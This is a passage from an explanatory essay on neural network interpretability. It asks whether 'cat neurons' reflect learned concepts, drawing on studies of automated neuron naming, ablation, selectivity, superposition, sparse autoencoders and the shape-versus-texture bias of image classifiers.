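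Räz's other suggestion, synthetic datasets that label parts and textures as well as whole animals, deals with this better. A researcher could then show the network as many pictures as the test requires, some of cats without pointed shapes and some of pointed shapes without cats, and would quickly find that the name "cat" doesn't fit the neuron in the example.

It is hard to decide what to vary. Ten properties that can each be present or absent already give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, before any changes of position or lighting. Researchers can vary only the properties they have thought of, so the problem of the incomplete list remains in a milder form. Räz himself says that finding a principled way to label the intermediate concepts would be a main challenge. Artificial pictures may also look unlike anything the network trained on. If a neuron failed to respond to a drawn cat from behind, the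 drawing style might be the cause. Synthetic data is useful for ruling out particular wrong names, but no finite set of pictures rules them all out.

### Letting a language model choose the name

Some networks have too many neurons or features for people to inspect, so researchers now often have a language model name them. The model reads the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a description. To score the description, a language model uses it to predict how the neuron will respond to other text, and the researchers compare the predictions with the real activations. People choose the text, the instructions and the scoring method, and the language model draws on what it learned from human writing.

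*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) objects that relying on a second model's predictions, rather than interpreting the activations directly, turns the explanation into a black box again. The scores were meant to answer such objections, since a description that predicts activations well must have captured something.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested what a good score is worth by applying the whole procedure to networks that had learned nothing. They used the Pythia family of language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and compared five versions:

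| Version | What the network contained |
|---|---|
| Trained | The normal weights after training |
| Initial | The weights from before training began |
| Fully randomised | Random weights, with the same average and spread as the trained ones |
| Randomised except for word codes | The same, but with the trained codes for words at the input and output |
| Noise control | The trained weights, but with a new random code each time a word occurred |

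The researchers trained sparse autoencoders instead of naming single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a much larger set of numbers, only a few of which are active at a time. Each number is called a "feature", and researchers hope features are easier to interpret than neurons. These autoencoders had 64 times as many features as activations, with 32 active at once.

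Heap and colleagues had the 70-billion-weight version of the language model Llama 3.1 describe 100 random features from each autoencoder. They then gave the model passages with certain words marked. In some passages the marked words were the ones that had activated a given feature, and in others they were not. The model had to identify the correctly marked passages using only the feature's description. The score was the probability that it would rank a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would give 0.5.

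For the largest Pythia model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the noise control scored close to chance. The random versions did worse in the smallest models, but their scores were generally much closer to the trained models' than to the control's. Other common measures of autoencoder quality, such as how accurately it rebuilt the activations, mostly followed the same pattern.

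A random network can produce features with accurate descriptions because its input is already structured. The word "small" enters the network with the same code every time, and the fixed random weights turn that code into similar activations. The autoencoder can then form a feature for "small", and Heap and colleagues found such a feature in one of their random networks. The noise control removes this regularity by changing a word's code each time it occurs. The researchers also used small artificial examples to explore whether random networks only preserve the structure of their input or strengthen it. They found some evidence for both and left the question open.

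They did find a difference that the scores had missed. For each feature, they worked out what share of its activation, in its top examples, fell on each word or piece of a word. They then calculated the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on word i. If a feature responds to only one word, the entropy H is 0. If its activation is spread evenly over eight words, H is 3 (with logarithms to base 2). In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, so features in later layers depended less on single words. In the random models, it tended to be low and did not rise this way. In the noise control, it was high throughout because the features had no consistent words to respond to.

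The observer, here a language model, sometimes gave features in random networks a meaning that went beyond matching a string of letters. One feature in a fully randomised network responded to the letters "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the language model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A feature in an untrained network responded to the word "papers". Its description mentioned academic papers and court documents, although the top example was about abrasive papers.

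So an intelligible name with a good average score is not enough to show that a network learned a concept. The text may have supplied the regularity behind the name, and the observer may have supplied the more interesting part of the description. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those from a random network.

But the descriptions scored worse in the noise control, where pure inventions should have scored just as well, so the experiment doesn't show that observers can find meaning anywhere. It also doesn't show that trained networks lack meaningful features, and Heap and colleagues explicitly decline to claim this. In the trained version of the largest model, some features responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions. The study covered only one family of models, one collection of text and one model to write the descriptions.

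The result may not carry over to pictures very well either. Words are symbols that people have already made, so a random language network starts with a separate code for "small", whereas a random image network starts with pixels, none of which stands for a cat. Heap and colleagues mention a similar contrast with board games, where earlier researchers found that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Le and colleagues had already run the control that Heap and colleagues recommend, an untrained network, and none of its neurons detected cats well. So the name "cat neuron", whatever its faults, describes something that was not there before training.

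### Can a name come with a guarantee?

The match between a neuron and the concept it is named after should at least be better than chance. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, test this by repeatedly shuffling the concept labels among the examples and measuring how strong a match appears by accident. They also correct for the number of neurons and concepts they test.

They applied the test to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, with hospital records as the data and several hundred diagnoses as the concepts. Less than 1% of the neurons responded to a particular diagnosis strongly and selectively enough to pass. The test is much stricter than requiring an IoU of 0.04, but the network and data are too different to compare the numbers directly.

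Knauer and colleagues also point out that a neuron's selectivity for a concept depends on which other concepts the researcher considers. They define selectivity as the neuron's association with that concept divided by the sum of its associations with all the concepts considered. If a neuron's association is 0.2 with cats, 0.1 with dogs and 0.1 with foxes, its selectivity for cats is 0.2/0.4 = 50%. If the researcher leaves out foxes, the same neuron's selectivity for cats rises to 67%.

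Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits on how wrong a name can be. They treat naming as machine learning in reverse, a search for a concept that matches a given neuron rather than a network that matches a given concept. This lets them apply existing results about how well a score on a sample predicts the score on all data of the same kind.

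If the score is accuracy, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured score of every concept on the list is within

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

of its true score. Here |C| is the number of concepts and n is the number of test pictures. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.023. Every score is then probably within 2.3 percentage points of the truth, and the chosen name is at most 4.6 points worse than the best name on the list.

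Lengthening the list to 10,000 concepts would raise r only to 0.025, so long lists do little statistical harm. They may be a bigger problem for users, because in Ramaswamy and colleagues' studies with people, explanations became much less useful once they involved more than 32 concepts.

Accuracy gives the tightest guarantee, but it is a poor measure for rare concepts, because a neuron that never fires gets nearly every picture right. IoU avoids this problem because it ignores pictures that have no cat and don't activate the neuron, but then fewer pictures count towards the guarantee. If only 500 of the 10,000 count, r rises to about 0.10. (Yan and colleagues compare whole pictures here, not pixels, so this margin does not apply directly to the scores in network dissection.)

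The same researchers also measure how stable a name is. They draw 100 new samples from the test pictures, allowing repeats, and name the neuron again with each sample. They then collect the most frequent names until these account for at least 95 of the 100 results. If the results were "cat" 70 times, "fur" 20 times, "whiskers" 6 times and "fox" 4 times, the neuron would get the set "cat, fur, whiskers". Unlike a single name, the set shows how much doubt remains. In their test on an image network, network dissection gave more stable and concrete names than a newer method that uses a model trained on pictures and text. The newer method gave a wider variety of names, including abstract ones such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

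Yan and colleagues prove that the set contains the right concept with at least a certain probability, but they have to assume that the right concept is on the list and matches the neuron better than the others by some margin. Räz objects that researchers can't know this. If the neuron responds to pointed shapes above round spots and the list contains only animals, "cat" could be the best match in all 100 samples.

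The guarantees also apply only to the kind of data the researchers sampled. Neuron 221 in BERT would probably have passed such a test on the Quora questions, because new samples of the same questions would have kept producing sentences about songs. The name was shown to be wrong only when researchers used text from Wikipedia and a collection of novels.

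## Is "cat" held in one neuron, and does the network use it?

A good name for a neuron describes when it is active, but not what the rest of the network does with its output. Freiesleben therefore sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The first is coactivation, meaning the part is active when the network receives an instance of the concept. The second is functional role, meaning that removing or altering the part removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. For example, a group of neurons represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer do familiar sums without it.

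Coactivation does not establish a neuron's functional role. A dashboard light comes on with a car's headlights, but removing its bulb leaves the road as bright as before. In the same way, a neuron could output 0.9 for every cat and 0 for everything else while all its weights to the next layer are zero. It would detect cats perfectly, but the network would not use it. Network dissection would not reveal this, because it measures only coactivation.

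### Deleting neurons

The direct way to test what a neuron contributes to a network is ablation, which means removing the neuron and seeing what the network can no longer do. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) used ablation to test whether neurons that clearly respond more to some kinds of picture than to others matter more than the rest. They studied three networks trained with labels: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They removed a neuron by fixing its output at zero for every picture, then measured how much worse the network did on pictures it had not trained on.

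They measured each neuron's preference with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8/1.0 = 0.8. The index is 1 for a neuron that is active for only one class and 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all classes.

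If a network relied mainly on selective neurons, deleting them should do the most damage. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so deleting more selective neurons tended to do less damage. That negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, deleting selective neurons did no more damage than deleting others. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for a wider audience, Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote that "cat neurons" were "no more important than confusing neurons", which respond to a seemingly random assortment of things.

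This study measured damage to the network's performance on all classes together, which can hide a large effect on one class. In a network with 365 classes, losing 23 percentage points of accuracy on one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points (23/365).

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single neurons and measured the change in accuracy for each class. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 types of scene. When they removed a neuron that responded to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing that neuron alone lowered accuracy for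 at least one class by more than 10 points.

The researchers also found that removing the five most important neurons for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number at random had almost no effect. Removing a more selective neuron also tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy for the class it affected most, although selectivity still predicted the overall drop poorly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with DeepMind's. This seems right, because a bed neuron can be important for recognising bedrooms without helping the network recognise airports.

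### Are the effects large enough?

Freiesleben is not persuaded, because he reads Zhou and colleagues' results as an average loss of about 8% for the affected classes, with the 50% loss as an extreme case. He also notes that network dissection linked as many as 37 neurons in one network to aeroplanes, and he expects that removing all 37 would only slightly reduce the network's ability to detect aeroplanes. He counts this as evidence that the neurons do not represent the concept.

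He did not test the prediction about the 37 neurons, and the effects of removing single neurons are a poor basis for it. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal and the network needs only one of them. Removing either one alone does no damage, but removing both destroys the ability.

The best reply to Freiesleben comes from an experiment that removed neurons in groups. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied another network that sorted pictures into 365 types of scene. They used training pictures to rank the 512 neurons in one of its later layers by how much each mattered for a given class. They measured the damage from removing neurons on different pictures, so a lucky choice of neurons cannot explain the results.

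| Neurons removed | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Guessing would score 50% on this test, and the full network scores 31.4 points higher. Removing four of the 512 neurons erases more than half of that advantage. Removing 20 erases nearly all of it, while accuracy over all 365 classes falls only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Results were similar for the other classes. When the researchers removed the 20 most important neurons for each class, the average score on that class's test was 53.0%.

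This answers the complaint that the effects are small, but it is less clear that it satisfies the condition about functional role. The four most important neurons for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which makes sense. However, the network had no output neuron for snow, so the experiment could show that it lost the ability to recognise ski resorts, but not whether it could still detect snow. Bau and colleagues also chose the 20 neurons by how much removing them reduced accuracy, regardless of which concepts they were labelled with. If a class depends on 20 neurons, that supports Freiesleben's view that a single neuron seldom accounts for a concept by itself.

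### Adding doors and removing trees

Networks that generate pictures allow a more direct test, because researchers can see how a neuron affects the picture. The neuron is active before the picture exists, so a tree neuron helps to draw trees rather than detect them.

Bau and colleagues tested a network that had learned, without labels, to generate pictures resembling photographs of churches. They used a separate program to mark the trees in the generated pictures, then found the 20 neurons whose activity best matched the marked areas. When they switched these neurons off, the total area of trees in 10,000 generated pictures fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed as they were, and where a tree had hidden part of a building, the network filled in walls and windows.

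They also found 20 neurons associated with doors and forced them to be highly active at chosen places. This usually produced a door when the place was on a building, especially where there had been a window, and the door's size and style suited the building. It almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree. López-Rubio takes such results as evidence that the network has learned how objects relate to their surroundings as well as what they look like. He points out that when someone adds a window to a room, the network may add reflections to the other objects.

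These experiments come closer to meeting both of Freiesleben's conditions. The researchers chose neurons because they were associated with trees or doors, and changing those neurons changed the trees or doors in the generated pictures. Freiesleben calls this line of work a strong step in the right direction, and thinks generating pictures probably requires a richer set of concepts than classifying them.

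The match between neurons and concepts is still incomplete. Nearly half of the tree area remained after researchers switched off the 20 tree neurons. A neuron associated with windows predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a generated picture would contain a large window, but many windows appeared when it was inactive. *GAN Dissection* (2018) reports that switching off the relevant neurons made tables and chairs in generated conference rooms smaller and sparser, but rarely removed them entirely. The paper suggests that the network had learned to treat chairs as an essential part of a conference room.

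### Can a network do without selective neurons?

Deleting neurons shows what a trained network depends on, but not whether the network had to develop that way. It can also underestimate a neuron's contribution when other neurons carry the same information. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found such duplicates, along with neurons that mattered for most classes, for a few, or apparently for none.

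Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided both problems by changing how selective the neurons became in the first place. They trained networks to minimise

classification error − α × average selectivity

with the same selectivity index as in the DeepMind study. A positive α rewards selective neurons and a negative α penalises them. Leavitt and Morcos left out the output neurons, which have to be selective for the network to give an answer.

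With ordinary training, one of their networks had an average selectivity of 0.35 and classified 51.6% of pictures correctly. Reducing its selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training, and it fell only below that. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting, and the strongest setting brought it down to about 25%. In another network, trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual level lowered accuracy by only about two points.

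Training might have moved the selectivity from single neurons into mixtures of neurons, where the index would miss it. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective mixture in each layer. These mixtures also became less selective overall, but hardly changed in the last two layers before the output. So those two layers still held clear information about classes, even when single neurons did not show it.

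In a blog post about the work, Meta AI (2020) compares selective neurons to a car's exhaust, which is related to its speed but does not propel the car. The post argues that if a network without cat neurons can recognise cats just as well, researchers should not try to understand networks by studying cat neurons.

This goes a little too far. Leavitt and Morcos showed that a network can learn to do without selective neurons, but an ordinary network that has them can still depend on them, as Zhou and colleagues showed. The results do rule out the stronger claim that recognising a category requires a neuron devoted to it.

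Selective neurons may form because they help a network early in training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity in the early and middle layers rises sharply in the first few passes through the training data, then falls again. Deleting selective neurons in those layers did much more damage during this early period than later. The paper concludes that the selective neurons that remain are left over from a stage when they helped the network to learn.

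### Why one neuron is often the wrong place to look

A network can separate cats from everything else without any single neuron doing so. Suppose a layer receives one number, which is about 1 for dogs, 2 for cats and 3 for foxes. A neuron that is active above some threshold can't pick out the cats, because any threshold low enough to include them also includes the foxes. A neuron that is active below some threshold can't either, because it would include the dogs. But if one neuron is active above 1.5 and another below 2.5, only cats activate both. Researchers call this a distributed code because the information is in the combination of neurons.

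*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for the features of a common kind of sparse autoencoder. One feature can isolate a category only if a flat boundary can separate the category's members from everything else. Several features together can isolate it as long as nothing else lies in the space between its members.

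Current networks trained without labels seem to spread their information about cats across many activations. The best single activation in DINOv2 indicated cats only moderately well, whereas a simple classifier that used all of DINOv3's activations was accurate across 1,000 classes. The two tests are too different for an exact comparison, but they suggest that the activations together hold much more information than the best one alone.

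Conversely, one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. *Zoom In* (2020) studied the best-known example, the neuron that produced the three conflicting pictures in Freiesleben's paper. According to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, the neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs or the fronts of cars, apparently not because of anything cats and cars have in common.

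Zhang and colleagues point out that "unrelated" means unrelated in human terms. In their theory, the set of inputs that activate a neuron is a concept, so a neuron is polysemantic only relative to a list of human categories. They cite Cammarata (2026), who argues that many of these neurons detect one coherent pattern. Perhaps the front of a car and the face of a cat share a visual pattern that people have no word for. The neuron would then be more coherent than it seems, but it still wouldn't be a neuron for cats.

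Neurons devoted to a single human concept are hard to find. For *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), Knauer and Rodner searched the 12 layers of TabPFN, a network for tabular data, for neurons that responded to one diagnosis. No neuron scored above 0.73 on their selectivity scale of 0 to 1. They concluded that some neurons were moderately selective but none were grandmother cells.

### Storing three features in two neurons

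A popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has neurons. The features then cannot each have their own neuron, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied superposition in small artificial networks, including one that stored five features in two dimensions.

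The principle is easier to follow with three features, here cats, cars and teapots. Suppose two neurons, which can output negative numbers, respond like this:

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Teapot | 0 | −1 |

The three rows, drawn as arrows on a flat surface, have the same length and are 120 degrees apart. Neuron 2 is polysemantic because it responds equally to cats and cars.

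A later layer can still recover the cat feature by computing 0.87 × neuron 1 + 0.5 × neuron 2 and replacing any negative result with 0. For a cat, this gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. For a car, it gives −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5, and for a teapot it also gives −0.5, so both become 0. Similar sums recover the other two features.

The method goes wrong when features occur together. If a picture contains both a cat and a car, the two rows add up to 0 and 1, and the layer recovers each feature at only half strength. If all three objects are present, the rows cancel out and the layer recovers none of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls this interference.

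Interference does little harm if the features are rare. If three objects each appear independently in 1% of pictures, about 1% of the pictures that contain any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of the pictures, half of all pictures contain at least two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions that interfere less.

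The example also shows how deleting a neuron can mislead. Suppose we remove neuron 2, which responds to cats and cars. Neuron 1 still separates cats from cars, and the layer recovers each at a strength of 0.75. But a teapot now produces 0 in both neurons, so the network can no longer detect teapots, even though neuron 2 did not seem to respond to them. Something similar may happen in real networks. According to Leavitt and Morcos, when Zhou and colleagues deleted a neuron, the class the network got worse at recognizing was not always the one that neuron responded to most.

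Superposition is not universal. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that some neurons match single features cleanly, although such neurons seem rare in large language models.

### How sparse autoencoders look for features

If a feature is a direction across many neurons, researchers need a way to find the direction. Sparse autoencoders, which Heap and colleagues applied to random networks, are the usual tool. They take the activations x of one layer and compute

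a = max(0, W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)
x̂ = W₂a + b₃

The list a holds the strengths of the features, and it is usually much longer than x. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x by adding up these directions in proportion to their strengths. The b terms are adjustable constants. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d)

so the autoencoder has to rebuild the activations accurately while keeping the total strength of the features low. The number of features d and the penalty λ are settings that the researcher chooses. Another common version has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each input, in which case the researcher chooses k.

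In the example with two neurons, a cat produces 0.87 and 0.5. If every feature's direction has length 1, two features that match the neurons could rebuild this exactly at a total strength of 0.87 + 0.5 = 1.37. A single feature pointing in the cat's direction could do the same at a strength of 1. The penalty therefore favours the cat feature, although no label mentions cats and neither neuron stands for them.

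### Do the features belong to the network or to the method?

The same penalty can produce features that the network does not use. Suppose a network has one direction for "cat" and another, at right angles, for "striped", and later layers use each separately. Rebuilding a striped cat from these two takes a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2. A "tabby" feature that points halfway between them needs a strength of only √2 ≈ 1.41. If the autoencoder has room for another feature, it may learn "tabby", and its "cat" feature will then be inactive for striped cats.

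Researchers have found this problem in practice and call it absorption. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a feature for words starting with S that failed to respond to "short" because a more specific feature for "short" had taken over part of its direction. Anyone using the general feature as a detector would miss those cases without knowing it.

Features also split when researchers make the autoencoder larger. In the survey's example, a single feature for "bank" may become one for investment banks and one for river banks, which is an improvement, or it may become several that respond to the word "bank" in any context. In a network for pictures, a smaller autoencoder might produce one feature for cats, and a larger one might produce separate features for tabbies, black cats and kittens. Researchers therefore can't learn how many concepts the network has by counting features, because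 they set the number of features themselves. But splitting doesn't show that the original group was imaginary, since cats and tabbies are both real groups.

The results also depend on chance. The survey, citing Paulo and Belrose (2026), reports that often fewer than 50% of the features stay the same when researchers retrain an autoencoder from different random weights (a different "seed"), even with the same network, data and settings. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare ones vary widely, and broader groups of related features are more consistent than single ones.

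This is a serious problem for any claim that a particular feature is one of the network's own units. If one run finds a feature and the next does not, the network can't have caused the difference, since it was the same both times. A feature that appears in every run is better evidence for such a claim. In a network trained on everyday photographs, a feature for cats might well be stable, since cats are common, although the survey's figures do not show this.

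Even perfect agreement between runs wouldn't prove that the features are the right ones, because every run applies the same penalty. In the tabby example, every run could make the same mistake. The survey describes the underlying problem as identifiability. If many feature directions are close to one another, different combinations of features can produce the same activations. Recent work has reduced this ambiguity by retraining a language model together with its autoencoder while keeping the features' directions at right angles. This makes the features easier to recover, but partly because it changes the network to suit the method.

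### Turning a feature up

Freiesleben's condition about functional role applies to features as well as neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* divides it into three tests. Removing the feature should remove the concept from the network's behaviour (necessity), activating the feature alone should produce the behaviour (sufficiency), and the effects should be limited to that concept (specificity).

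Turning some features and directions up or down changes a network's behavior in the way researchers expect. In language models, for example, adjusting one direction makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request. Results like this are much better evidence than a descriptive name, because they show that the rest of the network responds to the direction. But according to the survey, there may be other directions or structures for refusal that nobody has found.

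The two-neuron example shows why success at this test is not conclusive. Adding the true cat direction (0.87, 0.5) to the activations raises the sum for "cat" by 1. Adding (1, 0), which increases only neuron 1, raises it by 0.87. Someone who tried only neuron 1 would see nearly the full effect and might think they had found the cat feature. They would also lower the sum for "car" by 0.87, but would notice this only if they tested cars.

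Another way to check is to replace part of the network's activations with a reconstruction built from the features. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) did this in an 18-layer language model, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers all the layers at once. According to the survey, the altered model's top prediction matched the original's for only about 50% of the test passages. The features captured a substantial part of what the network was doing but also missed or distorted much of it.

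### The functional role of the 2012 neuron

The evidence for the original cat neuron shows only that it tended to activate when an image contained a cat face. The neuron had no function in the network after training, because it was in the highest layer and no later layer received its output. The network reconstructed its input from the outputs of the filters beneath the neuron, so deleting the neuron after training would not have changed the reconstruction. The network could therefore use whatever those filters encoded about cat faces without using the neuron that combined them.

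The neuron could have had a functional role only in Le and colleagues' separate experiment with labels, where they did not report deleting any top-layer neurons. A network trained to predict the next letter in product reviews is a rough parallel, because it also developed a selective neuron without category labels. That neuron tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Other researchers later deleted it, and Leavitt and Morcos describe the effect on performance as equivocal.

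The 2012 network contained a neuron that responded to cat faces, but this does not show that the network stored its concept of a cat there. The absence of such a neuron would not have been good evidence that the network lacked a category of cats, because Mareschal and colleagues' small autoencoders formed one without any cat neuron.

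## Is the network's category the same as the human category "cat"?

A network's category can match "cat" on ordinary photographs and still differ from the human category. A detector for cat fur, or for the rooms where people photograph cats, would also do well on those photographs. As with the neuron for pointed shapes above round spots, only pictures that the possible detectors would classify differently can show which one the network has learned.

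Freiesleben lists features that a network could use to tell sweaters from shoes. It could use their shape, which defines them, or pleats and shoelaces, which people also notice. It could use a fine texture typical of sweaters, which is reliable but which people don't use. Or it could use a colour or background that happens to go with sweaters in one collection of photographs. Only the colour or background would fail on photographs from elsewhere. The texture would still work on new photographs of sweaters, but a network that relied on it might also classify a woollen cushion as a sweater.

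### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks classify objects by shape or by texture. They took 160 pictures of objects from 16 categories, including cats, elephants and clocks, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. A program then redrew the objects with textures from other categories, producing 1,280 pictures. Outline drawings would have been simpler, but networks tend to do badly on any kind of picture they haven't trained on, so a failure would have been hard to interpret.

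People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The networks had trained on ImageNet with labels, and the researchers converted their answers to the same 16 categories. The score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

For a cat with an elephant's skin, "cat" counts as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer. The calculation excludes any other answer.

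| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

ResNet-50 gave a photograph of a cat a 71.1% probability of being a tabby. For a version of the photograph in which the cat had an elephant's skin, the network's top answer was "Indian elephant" at 63.9%, followed by a lemur and a black swan.

These networks were trained on more than a million pictures labelled by people, yet their categories still differed from the human ones. A label applies to a whole picture and doesn't specify which part or property is the reason for it. So labels alone don't ensure that a network learns the category people had in mind.

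Texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that combined evidence from patches nine pixels square but could not use the patches' arrangement. The correct class was among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. When trained and tested on these pictures, the patch network reached 10.0%, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. Training on the repainted pictures also raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Since the network's design was the same both times, its preference for texture came largely from the training pictures.

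### Is the shape score reliable?

Later researchers have found several faults in this test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that shape bias, being a ratio, does not show how often a network recognises either shapes or textures. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. A network's score may therefore rise only because it has become worse at recognising textures.

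Many of the pictures are also hard to make out. In one picture of a bear with the texture of clocks, the bear isn't visible. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. When networks could answer with any ImageNet class, they identified an average of 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures.

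Kim and colleagues made a replacement set that tests shape and texture separately, using categories that people can easily recognise by one or the other. Networks identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. They can evidently use shape much better than the older test suggested, but testing the cues separately doesn't directly show which one a network would follow when they conflict.

The elephant skin in the original pictures covered the background as well as the cat. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from the background but not from the object. With the networks and shapes unchanged, shape scores rose by as much as training on repainted pictures had raised them on the standard test.

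Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoided the forced choice by suppressing shape, texture or colour in a picture and measuring how much each change affected people and networks. They concluded that standard networks rely mainly on local shape, and that newer designs and training methods can substantially reduce this reliance. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

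The claim that networks go by texture is therefore too simple, even for the older networks. But the human category also involves more than local shape. A network that relied on the shapes of ears and eyes might accept a picture with those parts in the wrong places, which a person would not call a normal cat.

### Newer networks and more human-like training

Standard training still tends to produce a low shape bias. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, give a typical range of 20% to 40%, compared with about 90% for four-year-old children. They trained networks on pictures that started blurred, faint and nearly colourless and gradually became clearer. The schedule followed measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25, in more detail than Cai and colleagues' similar training.

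With 1.5 million labelled pictures, ordinary training gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The staged training raised these to 70% and 65.0%. Other settings raised the shape bias to 90%, but stronger settings generally reduced accuracy somewhat. The changes in contrast mattered most. Training with only those changes gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for training with only the changes in blur.

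Because the shape score has known faults, Lu and colleagues also used another test, in which the parts of a natural scene are arranged to form one of 16 abstract shapes. The table gives the share of pictures in which each system identified the shape.

| System | Shapes identified |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained on repainted pictures | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% |
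| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |
| ResNet-50, staged training tuned for shape | 36.2% |

Training on repainted pictures had produced one of the highest scores on the elephant-skin test, but it helped little here. A network can apparently learn to ignore texture without learning to put a whole shape together. The network with staged training did best but still missed nearly two-thirds of the shapes. (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger models have replaced them.)

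Lu and colleagues also checked which of these pictures produced similar activations. Most networks clustered the pictures by scene, and only networks with staged training clustered them by shape. A person could also sort the pictures by scene, so doing so isn't in itself a mistake. But people can easily see the shape too, while most of the networks seldom identified it even when that was the task.

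Two papers also find that the answer depends on training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still rely mostly on texture, while networks trained with guidance from language rely markedly more on shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that networks trained to generate pictures rely much more on shape than traditional classifiers do, although the results vary widely between kinds of object.

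### When the background stands in for the animal

A network can also learn a category based on something other than the object. Freiesleben gives the well-known example of a network that told huskies from wolves by whether there was snow in the background.

Suppose 95% of the wolf photographs in a collection contain snow and 95% of the husky photographs do not. A network that detects only snow will be right 95% of the time, and so might one that compares the animals' faces. If someone swaps the backgrounds of the wolf and husky photographs, the snow detector's accuracy falls to 5%, while the face detector's should hardly change. Fuchs's example, in which a network classified a cow at the seashore as a ship, is an accidental version of this test.

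According to Freiesleben, better-chosen or deliberately varied training pictures can often prevent such errors. He also argues that networks can't be learning only accidental cues of this kind, because engineers routinely adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data. This would not work if the network's features applied only to the original training pictures.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

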